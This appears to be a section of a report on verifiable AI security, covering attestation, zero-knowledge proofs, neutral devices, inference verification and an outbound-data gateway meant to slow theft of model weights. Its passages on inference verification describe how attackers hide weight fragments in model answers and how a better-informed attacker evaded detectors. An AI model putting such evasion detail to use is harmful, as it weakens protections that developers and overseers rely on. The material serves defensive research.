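An attestation proves that a chip holding a particular secret key started up with particular software. The manufacturer builds the key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its software carries an approved signature. A rival can then send the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with a hash of its software. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the hash against a list of approved programs. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old answer.

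The rival doesn't see the weights or the data the chip is processing, but it needs to know what the approved software does, so the developer has to publish the code or let someone inspect it. Attestation is most useful to a developer that encrypts its weights and releases the decryption key only to chips that pass the check. The rival then has evidence that those chips handle the weights under known rules, although the developer could still have an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

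Nvidia's H100 chips already have the necessary features, which cloud companies use to protect customers' data. Ansari thinks evidence based on these features is achievable in the near term, but that more research is needed to make it withstand a state with physical access to the chips. The studies Ansari reviewed also reported that the protection did not yet cover jobs spread across several AI chips, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Intel's SGX, an older system of this kind for ordinary processors, has had a long series of security flaws.

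Attestation replaces trust in an auditor with trust in a chipmaker. Two American developers that buy their chips from Nvidia may accept that, but a Chinese developer or government might not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for this approach.

### Zero-knowledge proofs: a computation met a rule

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a rival that it holds data matching a commitment and that an agreed program gives a certain result when run on those data, without revealing anything else.

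Suppose a developer wants to prove to a rival that fewer than 50 accounts can read its weights, without revealing their names or exact number. The developer commits to its access list, and both sides agree on a program that counts the entries and compares the total with 50. The developer's software turns each step of the program into equations and uses them to produce a short proof, which the rival's software can check quickly. If the list had 50 or more entries, the developer would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed. The proof does not establish that the list is complete, so an account missing from it might still be able to read the weights.

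Such proofs are practical for counting a list, but running a large AI model involves vastly more steps. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a proof for a model the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of one). A proof for a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours at 100 seconds per token and nearly six days at 1,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. For now, developers could use them for logs, access lists and settings, but not for the model's computation.

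### Neutral devices: both sides trust the machine

A computer that neither side controls can run the same check at close to normal speed. Both sides first inspect the machine. The developer then loads its encrypted data, and the machine runs an agreed program and outputs only a short answer, such as "pass". Afterward, both sides watch someone erase or destroy the memory. The answer proves that the agreed program gave this result on these data, and earlier commitments can tie the data to what the developer actually uses.

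Inspecting the hardware is difficult. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Random selection helps a little. If the developer buys ten identical machines, the rival can choose one at random for the job and take the other nine apart. A single rigged machine has only a 10% chance of being chosen, but inspection might miss a flaw built into all ten. Developers would also hesitate to load their weights into a machine that a rival had handled, so starting with access logs is more realistic. Baker and colleagues list building small, jointly secured clusters as one of the tasks that remain.

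IFP wants to put a device of this kind, a "guarantee processor", next to every AI chip, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. It would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the chip. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and disable the chip. IFP estimates that developing a prototype that works in realistic conditions would cost about $30 million over three years, far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo expects SL5 data centres to require. Industry could then finish developing the device. But IFP thinks companies are unlikely to build it in time by themselves, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

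Time is a bigger problem than money. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. If they began now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034, at least five years after Anthropic's earliest date for automated research. Devices that developers can attach to existing data centres could arrive much sooner.

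### Checking that answers come from the right weights

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that provides narrower evidence. Called "inference verification", it runs on the company's live service and checks that the outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes, which caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" because several methods can give high assurance, and the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thinks necessary.

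Rinberg and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, explain how such a check can work. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the operator can record the seed, the number that determines the random choices. A trusted second server repeats the calculation with the same seed and compares the results. This can expose an attacker who has taken over the first server and is hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

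The comparison is statistical because different computers round numbers slightly differently. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed even when nobody had interfered. On one open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues' method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. They estimate that stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model through a service's answers would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A model can typically process a finished answer three to ten times faster than it can write one, so checking every answer might add very roughly 10% to 33% to the computing bill. Checking only a sample would add less.

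The follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues shows that this is hard to turn into a reliable alarm. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first seriously suspicious token, it raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream of answers and missed one type of attack completely. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, provided normal traffic stays similar. It caught the simpler attacker in every simulated stream, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

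A better-informed attacker often avoided detection, at least over the 250 answers that each test covered. In one case, the attacker hid about 0.03 bits per token without being detected. At that rate, stealing 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. The technique is therefore much better at slowing the theft of weights than at protecting small secrets.

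Its value also depends on how much output the service produces. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, even with such checks, an attacker who controlled every output of a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days. They suggest either making the calculations exactly repeatable or removing the small differences.

Inference verification also requires someone to run a second server that holds the model's weights. Until neutral clusters exist to do this, it mainly helps the developer defend itself and gives anyone else, including rivals, only weak evidence.

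### A gateway that proves its own limit

A limit on outgoing data, like the cap in the draft SL5 standard, is easier to prove because a rival can check it without the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the only network connection out of the building passes through a sealed gateway that releases at most 5 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights through it takes at least

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days

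This is about six and a half months, roughly as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. A thief with no other way to get the model out would probably end up with an outdated one.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a "Secure Gateway Device" that could serve as a basis. It hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so a developer can later account for it. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because simple optical parts copy the light in a cable and let each side see what the other's equipment sends. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the complete design.

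An adapted version could prove the 5-gigabyte limit as follows:

1. The developer encrypts its outgoing traffic and sends it through one cable. Its own equipment shuts off the flow once 5 gigabytes have left that day.
2. The rival supplies a small counter. An optical splitter gives the counter a copy of the encrypted traffic, which it can measure but not alter.
3. Before installation, the rival stores a different secret code in the counter for each day and gives the developer the hash of every code.
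4. At midnight, the counter releases that day's code if no more than 5 gigabytes have passed. Otherwise it releases nothing.
5. The developer checks the code against its hash, to make sure the counter is not sending anything else, and forwards it to the rival at a fixed time.

The rival learns only that the limit held, and doesn't see the traffic, its exact volume or the network behind the gateway. The developer can't forge a missing code, because it has only the hashes. A rigged counter could leak at most one bit a day by withholding a code, and would cause a false alarm each time. Both sides have to seal the counter, the splitter and the cable between them, because a counter that received no traffic would also report that the limit had held.

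Daily codes reveal cheating much faster than audits. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, developers could sustain an upgrade that cost 40 only if they detected cheating within three months. The gateway would expose a broken limit the next day, but it would not show whether a developer had stopped vetting its staff.

The 200 days also depend on the thief having to move the full 1,000 gigabytes through one exit.

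| Situation | Minimum time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| Full-size weights, one gateway | 200 days |
| The thief compresses the weights to half their size | 100 days |
| The thief compresses them to a quarter | 50 days |
| Two sites hold the weights, each with its own 5-gigabyte limit, and the thief takes half from each | 100 days |
| One gateway, and inference verification keeps hidden data to 0.5% of the traffic | 40,000 days |

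The last figure, over a century, assumes that the check works as well as in Rinberg and colleagues' tests and that all outgoing traffic is model output. Their 200-day estimate allows 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, 200 times as much as this gateway. A strict limit is therefore simpler to prove but far more restrictive. At about four bytes per token, the gateway's 5 gigabytes a day can hold about 1.25 billion tokens. Streaming answers in the usual format adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, which reduces this to around 25 million. That might suit a research enclave but is much too little for a popular public service.

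A thief could also bypass the gateway by carrying out a drive, using a hidden cable or radio link, or stealing a backup from another building. The weights may also have been copied before the gateway was installed. Training secrets are small enough to send through the gateway, since a 10-megabyte document takes only about three minutes at its average speed. A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop sabotage from outside.

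A trusted person therefore still has to inspect the walls, cables and seals. The gateway makes that inspection much shorter and less intrusive, because the inspector does not need to read the developer's traffic or study its network.

### What the weaknesses of December 2026 change

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December matter more for some of these tools than for others. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies said the weaknesses pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's advice.

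Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the advice, which tells operators to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists. Its examples include most elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures, and pairing-based cryptography, which many compact zero-knowledge proofs use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys even before the discoveries. Garrett also points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so an algorithm's omission does not mean it is unsafe.

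If Valsorda is right, attestation is the most exposed, because it relies on signatures. Anyone who could forge a chip's signature could make unapproved software look approved. Valsorda thinks moving signatures to post-quantum methods has become urgent. The move may be slow, because replacing cryptography built into hardware can mean replacing the chip, as Ansari notes. Ansari describes one design, for chips that need a licence to keep running, that stores its elliptic-curve keys in read-only memory. IFP's guarantee processor would have updatable software, which helps, but the part that checks updates also needs a secure signature method.

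Someone who broke the mathematics behind common pairing-based zero-knowledge proofs could forge proofs of false statements, but old proofs would still hide the same information. Other zero-knowledge proofs need only hash functions, though they are longer. Nothing in the public advice suggests a problem with standard hash functions, so ordinary commitments should remain reliable, as should the gateway's daily codes, which also need only hashes.

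Old signatures need some care because, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, the weaknesses have always existed and somebody else may have found them earlier. A forged attestation backdated to 2025 could look just like a real one. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing hashes of their existing attestations now, which would prove that those records predate any later forgery. New devices should also let their owners change algorithms. The NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to have this ability, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

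### Where proof ends

These tools can check only the data and machines connected to them, but some important security claims concern people, places or unforeseen attacks.

| Claim | Tool | What the rival must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The March access log has not changed since April | Commitment | The log was complete and true |
| This server started with approved software | Attestation | The chipmaker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the chip |
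| The access list has fewer than 50 accounts | Zero-knowledge proof | The list matches the real system |
| At most 5 gigabytes a day left through this cable | Gateway | The seals are intact |
| These answers came from these weights | Inference verification | Whoever runs the second server is honest |
| No other copy of the weights exists | None | The whole claim |
| The staff are loyal | None | The whole claim |
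| The software has no unknown flaws | None | The whole claim |

A developer can support claims it cannot prove by proving related facts. It could prove that its records show two approvals for every use of the weights, but the two people might be working together. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program follows a written specification, but the specification may omit a method of attack. A grade such as SL4 combines provable and unprovable claims. A developer could prove that some of its controls are in place, but an auditor would still have to judge whether they would stop a state's hackers.

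For claims about people, Baker and colleagues turn to whistleblowers and interviews, which need much less preparation than new hardware. These methods work better when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knew of a hidden cable around the gateway had an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be 88% if 20 people knew, but only 19% if two did. A spy working alone would have no accomplice to report the theft.
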